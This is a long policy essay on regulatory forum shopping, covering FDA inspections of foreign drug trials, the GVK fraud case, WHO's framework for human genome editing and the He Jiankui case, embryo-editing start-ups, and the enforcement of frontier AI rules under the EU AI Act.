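Nobody can update the 0.7% figure from the American counts, because the FDA keeps no complete list of investigators. One of its databases has more than 350,000 names but covers only some investigators. Still, the imbalance in inspections between American and foreign sites seems to have lasted. About two-thirds of the investigators in a large sample of recent applications for brand-name drugs worked abroad, but only 28% of clinical research inspections between October 2011 and March 2023 took place there. FDA officials gave GAO two reasons. Domestic trials show how a drug works alongside American standards of care, and domestic inspections take less of the inspectors' time. Both reasons make sense for judging a drug, but they do not help participants in other countries.

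Severe penalties are rare even when inspectors find problems. The FDA decided that 3% of its inspections between 2012 and 2020 had revealed violations serious enough for regulatory action. Inspectors had recommended this classification more often, but reviewers at headquarters downgraded nearly 60% of those cases. Officials explained that trial investigators sometimes produced missing documents later, and that some faults did not violate the trial's protocol.

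The 3% understates what a sponsor risks. Reviewers can exclude a site's data without penalizing anyone, then test whether the drug still looks safe and effective. In a preliminary analysis of inspected applications for brand-name drugs from 2015 to 2019, the FDA found that its reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information in 21% of cases. For a company waiting to sell a drug, months of delay may matter more than a warning letter to a doctor in another country. But losing one site's data is much less damaging than losing access to the market, so the expected loss from cutting corners at a few sites is small.

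### Inspectors arrive after the risk

GAO estimates that 77% of the FDA's clinical research inspections supported a decision on a marketing application, by which time the research is usually over. Inspectors may find that a hospital enrolled people without proper consent, but too late to prevent it. FDA officials also said that many investigators never take part in another study, so they may have no chance to apply what they learned from an inspection.

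Acceptance conditions can protect participants only if sponsors fear, before a trial begins, that regulators will reject their data. That fear is a weak deterrent in early tests of drugs that companies later abandon, since the companies may never apply for approval. The Inspector General warned that companies were increasingly running early trials abroad without telling the FDA, and recommended that the agency encourage them to file investigational new drug applications. Filing would let the FDA examine the risks before anyone took the drug. Otherwise, participants depend on the local ethics committee and regulator, which a sponsor seeking lenient oversight can select by choosing where to run the trial.

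### The GVK case

European regulators have shown that a failed inspection can cost companies a great deal. In May 2014, French inspectors visited a site in Hyderabad run by GVK Biosciences, an Indian contract research company. Makers of generic medicines paid GVK to run bioequivalence studies, which test whether the body absorbs a generic drug the same way it absorbs the original. The inspectors found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), apparently for at least five years.

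EMA then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had studied at the site. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 and keeping more than 300 on the market because their makers had enough data from elsewhere. If patients had no adequate alternative to a medicine, national authorities could keep it on sale while its maker produced new data. GVK disputed the findings, and later that year India postponed trade talks with the EU in protest.

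Regulators had reason to suspend 700 products even though EMA found no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective. The regulators could no longer trust the studies that showed the products worked like the originals, and the heart recordings were also meant to protect the volunteers. Accepting the data because nobody had yet come to harm would have removed much of the reason to keep honest records.

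The suspensions also rightly made the generic companies bear the loss, since they had chosen the laboratory. They lost sales even if they knew nothing about the manipulation, which gives sponsors a reason to check a contractor's work before a regulator does. One country's inspection led to action across the EU because member states share a legal standard and a procedure for deciding on medicines together. The FDA and EMA share neither, so their cooperation is weaker.

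Still, the fraud lasted for years before anyone acted on it, and European regulators kept accepting GVK's studies during that time. In the United States, GAO found that regulations on bioequivalence studies for most generic drugs did not specifically require following the protocol or keeping the study records. FDA inspectors could report such failures, and reviewers could disregard the data, but inspectors usually could not cite the failures as violations. About half of the agency's inspections of bioequivalence studies were abroad, often in India. In 2020 the FDA announced plans to revise the regulations, but by early 2024 it had postponed the draft five times.

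### Where companies hold trials, and why

Enforcement is patchy but has sometimes been severe, so it could plausibly have reduced forum shopping. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know how many trials moved because of lenient review. In nearly all the available studies, they instead counted trials or asked sponsors about their preferences.

The Duke researchers who warned in 2009 about American companies moving overseas counted 509 late-stage trials by the 20 largest US-based drug companies in registry entries from November 2007. About a third ran entirely outside the United States. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 80% of the applications it examined included foreign data, and that 78% of participants in trials with complete records had enrolled abroad.

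Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites and 58% of the foreign participants, and its ethics committees have no reputation for being easier than American ones, so the locations do not suggest a general move to lenient countries. The figures for Central and South America look more suspicious, because the region had 26% of the foreign participants at only 7% of the foreign sites.

But a few very large trials distort these figures. One Swedish trial enrolled almost 83,000 people. Without it, Western Europe's share of foreign participants drops to roughly 35%, and the share for Central and South America rises to about 40%. One vaccine trial probably accounts for most of the Latin American total as well. In 2008 the FDA approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, after a trial of about 63,000 babies, nearly all in Latin America. Testing such a vaccine requires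 a very large number of infants in places where the disease is a serious problem, so the company might have gone there even if every ethics committee in the world were equally strict.

Sponsors also emphasize practical matters when they explain where they run trials. Gehring and colleagues (2013), in *Factors influencing clinical trial site selection in Europe*, surveyed 485 people in 34 countries who worked for drug companies, contract research organizations and academic trial units. When judging a country's research environment, respondents gave more weight to the number of eligible patients, the speed of approval and the presence of disease management networks than to costs or government incentives. They rated Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, none of which is known for weak oversight, as the best places in Europe for trials.

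This survey is useful evidence against the idea that companies mainly look for poor protection, but it has two limits. Few respondents would say they prefer careless reviewers, and "speed of approval" could describe either a committee that works efficiently or one that barely reads the protocol. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare committees' decisions as well as their waiting times. Moving a trial to a fast committee that rejects bad studies is reasonable and is not forum shopping.

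In 2009, undercover investigators working for the US Congress sent a made-up study of a surgical gel to three American ethics committees. Two rejected it and the third approved it. Three committees are far too few to estimate how common lax review is, but these three reached different decisions under the same national rules, so adopting a common standard across countries cannot be expected to remove such differences.

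### What happened when countries changed their rules

Changes in the law offer a better chance to learn about cause and effect because their dates are known. Four such changes are relevant to forum shopping, but each is hard to interpret.

The EU's clinical trials directive, which took effect in 2004, set common requirements for member states, but companies still had to apply separately in each country. When the European Commission proposed replacing the directive in 2012, it reported that applications to run trials in the EU had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011, and that the average delay before a trial started had grown by 90%, to 152 days. The Commission warned against blaming the whole decline on the directive. The period began three years after the rules took effect and included a financial crisis. Even if the directive was responsible, companies may have left because of duplicated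 paperwork rather than stricter protection.

Since January 2022, a replacement regulation has let sponsors file one application for trials in several EU countries. EFPIA, the European industry association, reported in 2024 that Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. Most of that decade came before the new system, so the figures are weak evidence of its effect. Europe's share could also have fallen just because trials grew faster elsewhere.

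India tightened its rules in 2013, after its Supreme Court criticized the oversight of trials. Sponsors faced new duties to compensate injured participants, and investigators had to record the consent process on video. Approvals of new trials fell by more than half between 2012 and 2013. This is the most suggestive of the four cases, because the reforms aimed to protect participants. But approvals were already declining, the reforms brought long delays, and companies complained that they could not predict how much compensation they would owe. The drop also does not show whether sponsors moved the same studies to more lenient countries, moved them to stricter ones or abandoned them.

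Between 2015 and 2018, China tightened its checks on trial data and sped up trial approvals. In July 2015 its regulator told companies behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check their trial data or face penalties, and they withdrew most of the applications. China joined ICH in 2017. From 2018 a company could start a trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. Chinese authorities counted 2,602 registered drug trials in 2020 and 4,300 in 2023. This growth suggests that lenient review was not China's main attraction for sponsors, but faster approval and heavy investment in Chinese drug companies could easily have outweighed any deterrent effect of the crackdown on bad data.

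### Why the counts cannot settle it

None of the four comparisons includes an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Judging the effect of GCP's spread raises the same problem on a larger scale. Trials moved abroad while ICH's standard was spreading, but so did manufacturing, medical training and the market for medicines. The number of trials held abroad can even rise while forum shopping falls. Suppose 100 trials move in a year before countries adopt a common standard, 20 of them for lenient review, and 150 move in a year afterwards, only five of them for lenient review. The number of trials moving has grown by half and forum shopping has fallen by three-quarters, but a registry would show only the growth.

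Harmonization may have caused some of that growth. A shared standard lets companies use data from a trial in one country to seek approval in another, which makes it cheaper to move trials, whether to find patients or to find lenient ethics committees. It can also reduce the number of trials in some countries. The Inspector General noted that companies sometimes run a trial in a country only because its regulator demands local data. They no longer have that reason if the regulator starts accepting foreign results.

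There is strong evidence that acceptance conditions give regulators a usable sanction, since regulators have used them to exclude data and suspend hundreds of medicines. There is reasonable evidence that inspectors find real problems, though they visit few foreign sites and usually arrive too late to protect the participants. The evidence that any of this reduced forum shopping is very weak, as is the evidence that common standards made it worse.

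The timing of two FDA rule changes allows a better test of forum shopping. The agency changed its condition for accepting foreign drug trials in 2008 but did not change the one for medical devices until 2019. Researchers could compare how the locations of drug and device trials changed between those years, using countries with similar costs and patient numbers but different records of ethics review. If drug trials shifted away from countries with lenient review and device trials did not, the new condition would be a likely reason. This would not be proof, because drugs and devices differ in many other ways, but it would come much closer to measuring forum shopping than another count of trials abroad.

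## The WHO framework and registry for human genome editing

A regulator's power to refuse trial data does not constrain researchers who never seek marketing approval, such as He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018. Ethics review, hospital oversight and trial registration could still have stopped him, but he got past all three. WHO responded with an expert committee, a registry and a governance framework, though it cannot make anyone follow its advice.

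### How He Jiankui got past the existing checks

He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus needs to enter most cells. Twin girls were born from the embryos he edited. According to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*, he admitted in the week of his announcement that the edit had failed in one of them. A Chinese geneticist thought the edit might have disabled the gene in the other twin but had also created an altered protein that nobody had studied.

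China already prohibited the editing that produced the CRISPR babies. Grens reports in *Scientist Forged Ethical Reviews for CRISPRed Babies* that investigators for Guangdong province accused the scientist of fabricating ethics documents, evading supervision and using banned techniques. He worked in his own country and broke its rules, so this was not forum shopping. Harmonization would not have stopped him, because China had the right rule but nobody checked whether his ethics approval was real.

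The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, an essay by sociologist Joy Zhang and bioethicist Ruipeng Lei, explains how He Jiankui evaded oversight at four institutions. Chinese institutions often knew little about one another's work, so he could present one hospital's supposed ethics review for work at another. Participants signed a consent form that read more like a business contract, written to protect the researchers from legal claims.

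The trial registry came closest to catching him. Caixin Global's account gives this sequence:

- **March 2017.** The trial began, according to the dates in the registry entry.
- **Early November 2018.** The twins were born, by the scientist's own account.
- **8 November.** The registry told him that the trial did not meet its requirements.
- **26 November.** He announced the births.
- **28 November.** He had still not answered the registry's questions about ethics review, consent, the trial's design and conduct, and funding.
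- **30 November.** The registry began listing the trial as "suspended or paused".

China's registry requires researchers to register before they recruit anyone. He Jiankui applied only weeks before the story broke, long after he had recruited couples. But the entry was public, and Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found it and reported the project shortly before the scientist announced the births.

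Registration therefore worked well for detection, because the registry's staff asked the right questions and an outsider could see the entry. But the trial had already produced two children, and the staff could only refuse to register it. Caixin Global found that the penalty for breaking the registry's rules was unclear. Zhang and Lei write that no authority reviewed the record He Jiankui submitted to China's database. The two accounts are consistent if the registry's staff queried the application but no government body reviewed it.

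Detection also depended on the scientist's choice to register. He probably registered so that he could publish, since leading medical journals require registration. A clinic that wants paying customers and has no interest in publishing could stay out of the registry.

A Chinese court later convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. This penalty, under national criminal law, was much heavier than any that an ethics committee, registry or journal could impose. After his release he began advertising to patients a planned gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Zhang and Lei invited him to a public meeting in February 2023, where he refused to take questions. Chinese media then challenged him for the first time about the new project, and he stopped advertising online. By 2025 he was vowing to resume work on gene-edited babies, NPR reported (Stein,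 2025).

In 2023, China revised its ethics rules to cover research on embryos and fertilized eggs and to penalize researchers who fabricate an ethics review or use one hospital's review for work at another. Zhang and Lei welcome these changes but point out two gaps. The rules do not directly address privately funded research. They also require researchers to record their studies in a national database but do not require anyone to review the records, so a false one could go unnoticed.

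### WHO's committee and Russia's refusal

In December 2018, WHO set up an expert committee of 18 members from all its regions. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge, co-chaired it. The committee worked on governance, while a separate commission run by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society examined whether heritable editing was safe and effective.

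At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee asked WHO to start work on a registry. In July, on the committee's advice, WHO's Director-General said it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical uses of heritable editing. He asked regulators and ethics authorities everywhere not to approve any.

Before this request, in June 2019, Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, had said publicly that he wanted to implant edited embryos in women with HIV. He later proposed to help deaf couples have children who could hear. Russia's health ministry replied that existing policy restricted how clinics could use assisted reproduction, and that the ministry would not approve the research. In its recommendations, WHO's committee cites this as proof that governments heeded the Director-General's request.

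Russia's response is the best evidence that a statement without legal force can help stop an experiment. But the ministry relied on rules it already had, so it might have refused anyway. It was also easy for the ministry to step in because Rebrikov had announced his plan and said he would seek official approval, whereas He Jiankui had kept his work secret.

The registry followed in August 2019 and the committee's framework in July 2021. The committee had considered proposing a permanent international body and looked at models such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and UNESCO's work on ethics. All would have cost considerably more than anyone was then spending on governing genome editing. The committee settled for asking WHO to work with other organizations on an ongoing process for finding points of agreement.

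The framework is mostly a set of values, questions and policy tools that governments can use to write their own rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy body, found much to applaud in the committee's documents but called the framework "a delicatessen of useful heuristics". This description is fair, and it matters for forum shopping because two governments could work through the same questions conscientiously and reach opposite answers, leaving the gap between their rules as wide as before. The committee acknowledged that countries with different political systems, histories and religions will probably prefer different rules.

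### What the registry can and cannot show

A trial reaches WHO's genome editing registry in three steps:

1. The researcher registers the trial in a primary registry, which is a national or regional database such as China's.
2. The primary registry sends its records to the International Clinical Trials Registry Platform, where WHO combines records from around the world.
3. WHO selects the trials that use genome editing and lists them in its specialized registry.

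The committee asked primary registries to use a keyword such as "human genome editing", because a search can miss a trial that researchers describe in other terms.

The registry's first phase covers clinical trials of both heritable editing and somatic editing, which changes cells in a patient's body without affecting descendants. By 2021 it was in practice a list of somatic trials, since no authority had approved a heritable one. A planned second phase would add laboratory research on embryos, even when nobody intends to start a pregnancy. In mid-2026 WHO still said the registry "will" cover this research, so the second phase had apparently not begun. That phase will be harder to set up because national trial registries do not collect laboratory research. The committee wanted scientists to develop a separate database for such work, which still needed a host.

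The registry is small. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, an article on governance in Africa, counts 93 studies, of which 48 are clinical trials registered since 2021 whose records mention gene editing.

The registry's coverage varies with the type of work:

| Activity | Would it appear in WHO's registry? |
|---|---|
| A registered trial of gene editing in adults with a disease | Yes, if the search picks it up |
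| Laboratory editing of embryos with no pregnancy planned | No, unless the second phase begins |
| A registered trial that implants edited embryos | Yes |
| A clinic that sells embryo editing without registering a trial | No |

The registry therefore misses the early work that could give authorities time to act, as well as the clinics with the most to hide. The committee recommended that a small group of experts monitor entries and publicly flag trials of concern. Science Africa reported in July 2021 that WHO would convene such a group to consider how to do this. Monitoring will help with suspicious entries, like He Jiankui's, but not with trials that are never registered. If one in ten rogue clinics registered and reviewers spotted half of those, they would catch 5% of rogue clinics. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 10%.

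The committee also wanted WHO to start reviewing progress on its recommendations within three years and finish within another 18 months, by January 2026 at the latest. According to the article on African governance, WHO had published no such review by the end of 2025.

### A clinic in a country with minimal rules

The committee illustrated its framework with seven invented cases. In one, which is close to a pure case of forum shopping, a fertility clinic offers heritable editing alongside in vitro fertilization (IVF) and genetic testing of embryos. The clinic deliberately set up in a country with minimal rules, and it advertises to customers around the world.

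WHO's committee identifies three problems. The clinic can present embryo editing as an advanced fertility service and so avoid the rules for research. Commercial interests may override health and ethical ones, and wealthy foreigners may use the host country's medical resources and rely on local women as egg donors or surrogates. Because national rules differ, customers can buy the service abroad even if their home countries ban it.

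The committee suggests several responses:

- Governments can cooperate on rules, since the fertility industry is global.
- Accreditation schemes can make disreputable clinics less credible, and accredited clinics can help to expose them.
- Countries that ban heritable editing can review how they train clinicians, so that fewer are willing to work in such clinics.
- The public can debate whether and how anyone should use the technology.

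None of these would close the clinic. Accreditation might put off careful customers, but a couple willing to fly abroad for an edited embryo may not care whether the clinic is accredited. Training might reduce the supply of willing staff, but a clinic needs only a few.

The committee also asks governments whether they have rules for their own researchers and clinicians who go abroad to do what is illegal or unethical at home. Such rules would be a stronger response if the clinic's embryologists could lose their licences or face prosecution on returning home, because these penalties would apply even though the clinic never seeks marketing approval. The committee only raises the question here, but in another scenario, about somatic editing, it recommends that countries with advanced research make sure their researchers meet the same standards abroad as at home.

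In that other scenario, a team from a rich country wants to test a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in West Africa, where the disease is most common. The team has a good reason to run the trial there, so the committee concentrates on how the team should treat participants. The committee sees an emerging consensus that a control group should receive the global standard of care when the funder comes from a high-income country. This position agrees with critics of the AZT placebo trials and is clearer on the point than the Declaration of Helsinki.

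### Oversight and confidential reporting

The committee recommended that WHO's Director-General declare that research on human genome editing, whether somatic or on eggs, sperm and embryos, should take place only in countries with their own policy and oversight for this work.

This would reverse the usual assumption that research is allowed unless a law forbids it. A researcher could no longer claim to be acting responsibly just because the host country had no relevant law. But the recommendation is aimed at countries without rules, and a country with permissive rules could satisfy it. A government that wanted to attract embryo-editing companies could pass a short law and appoint a friendly committee, and WHO could not overrule it.

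The other recommendation was a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. It would include a clear reporting procedure, transparent investigations, and protection for people who come forward. WHO would receive reports at first and pass each one to the body best placed to act, such as a national regulator, a funder or a journal.

A reporting mechanism would address a weakness that the registry cannot. Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans before he made them public, and the committee found no evident global mechanism for reporting them. An experiment on embryos needs embryologists, nurses and suppliers, so even a secret project has potential informants. In 2021, WHO promised to bring organizations together to develop a reporting mechanism. WHO's current overview of the committee's work mentions the registry and the Director-General's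 statement but no reporting channel, which suggests slow progress, though the page could be out of date.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

When the committee published its framework, the people known to have pursued gene-edited babies were individual scientists. By 2025, several American start-ups had raised the possibility of creating them. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a June 2025 conference in Berkeley where scientists, entrepreneurs and investors discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to produce smarter or stronger children.

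These companies cannot legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has attached a provision to its annual spending bills that prevents the FDA from considering studies that would do so. Such studies need the FDA's permission, so the provision works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it every year. Participants at the Berkeley conference said it might be dropped, and NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected change because the Trump administration favored deregulation and supported IVF.

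The ban protects patients in the United States, but it also gives companies a reason to operate abroad. Unlike a drug company, an embryo-editing company has no legal home market to lose. Its customers can travel, so it could treat them there without applying to the FDA.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, is the best-known example. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. According to the opening of that report, reproduced by AllSides, executives had said privately that they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. The company's backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The newspaper also reported that Preventive was considering working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible, according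 to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

Preventive disputes this account, telling reporters that it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. The company says it aims to find out whether newer editing methods can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, describes this as responsible advancement. Jamie Metzl, who served on WHO's committee, told NewsNation that trying to edit embryos for birth now would be "Nuremberg style human experimentation".

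Both accounts could be true, because a company can do only laboratory work today while its executives look for somewhere to take the next step. Exploring a jurisdiction means asking lawyers, officials and clinics what would be possible, which harms no one and may lead a company to drop the idea. Implanting an edited embryo exposes a woman and a future child to risks that nobody can yet measure. The reports about Preventive describe interest in the Emirates but no permission from the authorities there, and there is no public evidence that the company has implanted an embryo.

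If Preventive went ahead in the Emirates because the United States would not review its work, this would be forum shopping even if Emirati reviewers were careful. Companies might also have medical reasons to work abroad. Genetic testing already lets most at-risk couples choose an unaffected embryo, so editing would mainly help those whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Undark cites one estimate of fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. Another estimate suggests there may be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all inherit sickle-cell disease. A company that opened a clinic there for these couples could much more credibly claim to be following patients than one that chose a country for its flexible rules.

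Other entrepreneurs have talked more openly about going abroad. Chase Denecke, co-founder of Bootstrap Bio, suggested in a podcast that his company might test gene editing on adults, not embryos, in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told the Berkeley conference that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months, referring to implanting edited embryos. His estimate was a guess rather than a company plan, but it shows that people in the field think they can choose which country's rules to work under.

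Cathy Tie has taken a different approach. In August 2025 she launched Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, which according to NPR was the first company to announce publicly that it planned to pursue gene-edited babies. She said she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", and that He Jiankui, to whom she had briefly been married, was not involved in the company. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Her new company, Origin Genomics, says it will operate only in the United States, with independent ethics oversight and in compliance with federal and state rules. In September 2026 it was testing its technology on cells in New York. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

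Origin's promise is voluntary, but keeping it makes commercial sense. A company that works openly in the United States can lobby Congress to change the law, and would benefit more than a secretive rival if Congress did. Manhattan Genomics had already called for changes to the provision.

Patents also give private institutions some control. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses important editing tools on the condition that they are not used for heritable modification. WHO's committee saw this as a useful supplement to regulation but noted that patents apply only in particular countries. A clinic could move to a country where the patent has no force, which would be another kind of forum shopping.

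### The embryo-editing results of 2026

Scientific progress is making these questions more urgent. On 1 June 2026, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues released results from base editing in human embryos. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that it worked efficiently and avoided the large chromosomal damage common with the older method of cutting both strands. It still made some edits in the wrong place, and some embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same changes.

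Mosaicism is a serious obstacle because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. Suppose 80% of an embryo's cells carry the correct edit and the clinic tests five cells chosen at random. All five would look correct about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), and the clinic would miss the mosaicism. Egli's team plans to look for ways to avoid mosaic embryos and to test base editing on embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics usually test and freeze them.

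The Center for Genetics and Society, which follows the politics of genetic technologies, reports that the Columbia researchers cautioned against reading their work as a basis for treatment. However, Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for IVF patients, would support the next stage of the work. WHO's committee had suggested funding conditions as one way to govern genome editing, but these have no effect on researchers who use private money. The US government cannot attach such conditions to grants for research on human embryos because it does not fund that research.

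The research also has uses besides reproduction. In June 2026, the University of Cambridge announced its own base-editing experiments on embryos, which investigated what the gene NANOG does in early development. If WHO's planned second phase covered both projects, outsiders could follow how close the science was getting to clinical use. At present they have to rely on what researchers and companies publish.

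### Calls for stronger rules

In May 2025 three organizations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a 10-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They repeated the call in November, after news reports about the start-ups, and asked for enforceable global governance (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) that heritable editing should wait at least ten years because there is little medical need for it, nobody has shown that it is safe, and the ethical questions are unresolved.

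Companies that develop somatic therapies may have sound arguments for a moratorium, but they also have a commercial reason to support one, since another scandal involving gene-edited babies could damage public trust in their products.

A moratorium could still lapse or fail to bind anyone. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary one in June 2026, soon after the Columbia results, so earlier calls had evidently not settled the matter. The underlying problem, according to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, is that no comprehensive treaty covers genome editing, and existing international statements, like the Declaration of Helsinki, depend on national authorities to adopt them.

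In 2024, South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council issued detailed guidelines that set out a regulated path for research on heritable editing and anticipated that clinical use might follow. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* argues that the guidelines contained serious ethical safeguards, and that critics wrongly treated planning for edited children as permission to create them. But the council had consulted only research ethics committees. After scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, it withdrew the section in 2025 and replaced it with an open-ended placeholder. A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

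The withdrawal is evidence that disapproval can make a government back down, although critics also objected to how the council had consulted. It also exposes a weakness in WHO's recommendation on oversight. A country could satisfy that recommendation with a detailed policy that permits research most others reject. A country that withdraws its policy may leave researchers unsure what is allowed. Under the committee's approach, work should not go ahead when it is unclear whether it is allowed, but the host country has to enforce this.

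In a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that they want enforceable rules before embryo editing moves towards clinical use. The main obstacle is still persuading governments to fund an international body and give it authority over their own clinics.

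### Has disapproval worked, or has nobody tested it?

Shared disapproval may have helped prevent a repeat of He Jiankui's experiment, which remains the only publicly known case of children born from edited embryos. Since 2018, Russia has refused Rebrikov, South Africa has withdrawn its guidelines, and the best-known start-ups have either denied planning a pregnancy or promised to obey US law. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the US funding provision has "held a line" and allowed time for debate.

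The norm may instead have held because hardly anyone has been able to break it. The older editing method often damaged chromosomes, and in 2020 the commission on safety saw no way for a clinic to check that every cell in an embryo had the right edit. A cautious company would have waited even if every government had approved. Edited babies may also have been born in secret. The births from He Jiankui's experiment became public partly because he wanted recognition and registered his trial, and a clinic that did neither might go unnoticed.

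The evidence supports a narrower version of the optimistic view. Disapproval has influenced governments, and it probably deters scientists who depend on universities, journals and public reputation. It has not yet been tested against a company that has private money, a reliable technique and a country willing to host it. The start-ups now have money, and the Columbia results brought a reliable technique closer. Robin Lovell-Badge, who served on WHO's committee, told Undark that the technology is not ready but is "definitely getting there".

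Opinions differ on how long that leaves. The gene therapy organizations estimated in 2025 that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said that June that clinical use could be three to five years away. If she is right, companies may be ready to choose a country to operate in before governments agree on what that country should require.

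## Frontier AI rules today and the ways developers can avoid them

A drug company earns nothing from a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but an AI developer can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, and in most countries it can sell access without approval. A rule on frontier AI that is triggered by release may therefore leave out everything the developer does with the model beforehand, whereas a rule triggered by training applies before the developer gains anything from it.

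### Voluntary commitments and shared tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments cover the period before release, but each company sets its own limits and faces no penalty for exceeding them.

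In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. The companies describe their own practices, much as regulators did in ICH's survey, but ICH also asked drug companies about the regulators' practices.

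Governments do joint technical work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya but not China.

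The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It does not cover tests of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools), attempts to break a model's safeguards, or measures of how likely a model is to misbehave. However, NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which members practised testing agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

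ICH also started with a narrow practical problem, the stability testing of medicines. But ICH members have to implement its key guidelines, whereas the network's document advises outside evaluators and does not oblige any developer to give them access. The network's members also have their own agendas. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, promised that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

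The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary too, but it has a law behind it. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security concerns only the most advanced models. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. A company that stays out still has to obey the Act, and can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

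### Binding laws

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks.

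These duties apply to a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission then applies them to the model's whole life, starting with the main training run. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Act therefore covers training, but only for models that the developer brings to the EU.

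The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for changes. Providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information. Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff, and cites a report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Experts describe the office's strongest power differently. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. But under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Christoph treats this as a power to require those steps. The two views are close, because the Commission cannot remove a model itself but can, under the Act, fine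 a provider that ignores such a request.

This affects how much a developer stands to lose. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company earns 100 worldwide, 20 of it in the EU, and that obeying the Act would cost 2. If the worst outcome is a single fine of 3, the company saves money by breaking the rules unless the chance of paying the full fine is at least two in three. If it could lose the whole EU market, a threat that drug regulators can make, a one in ten chance would be enough to make it comply.

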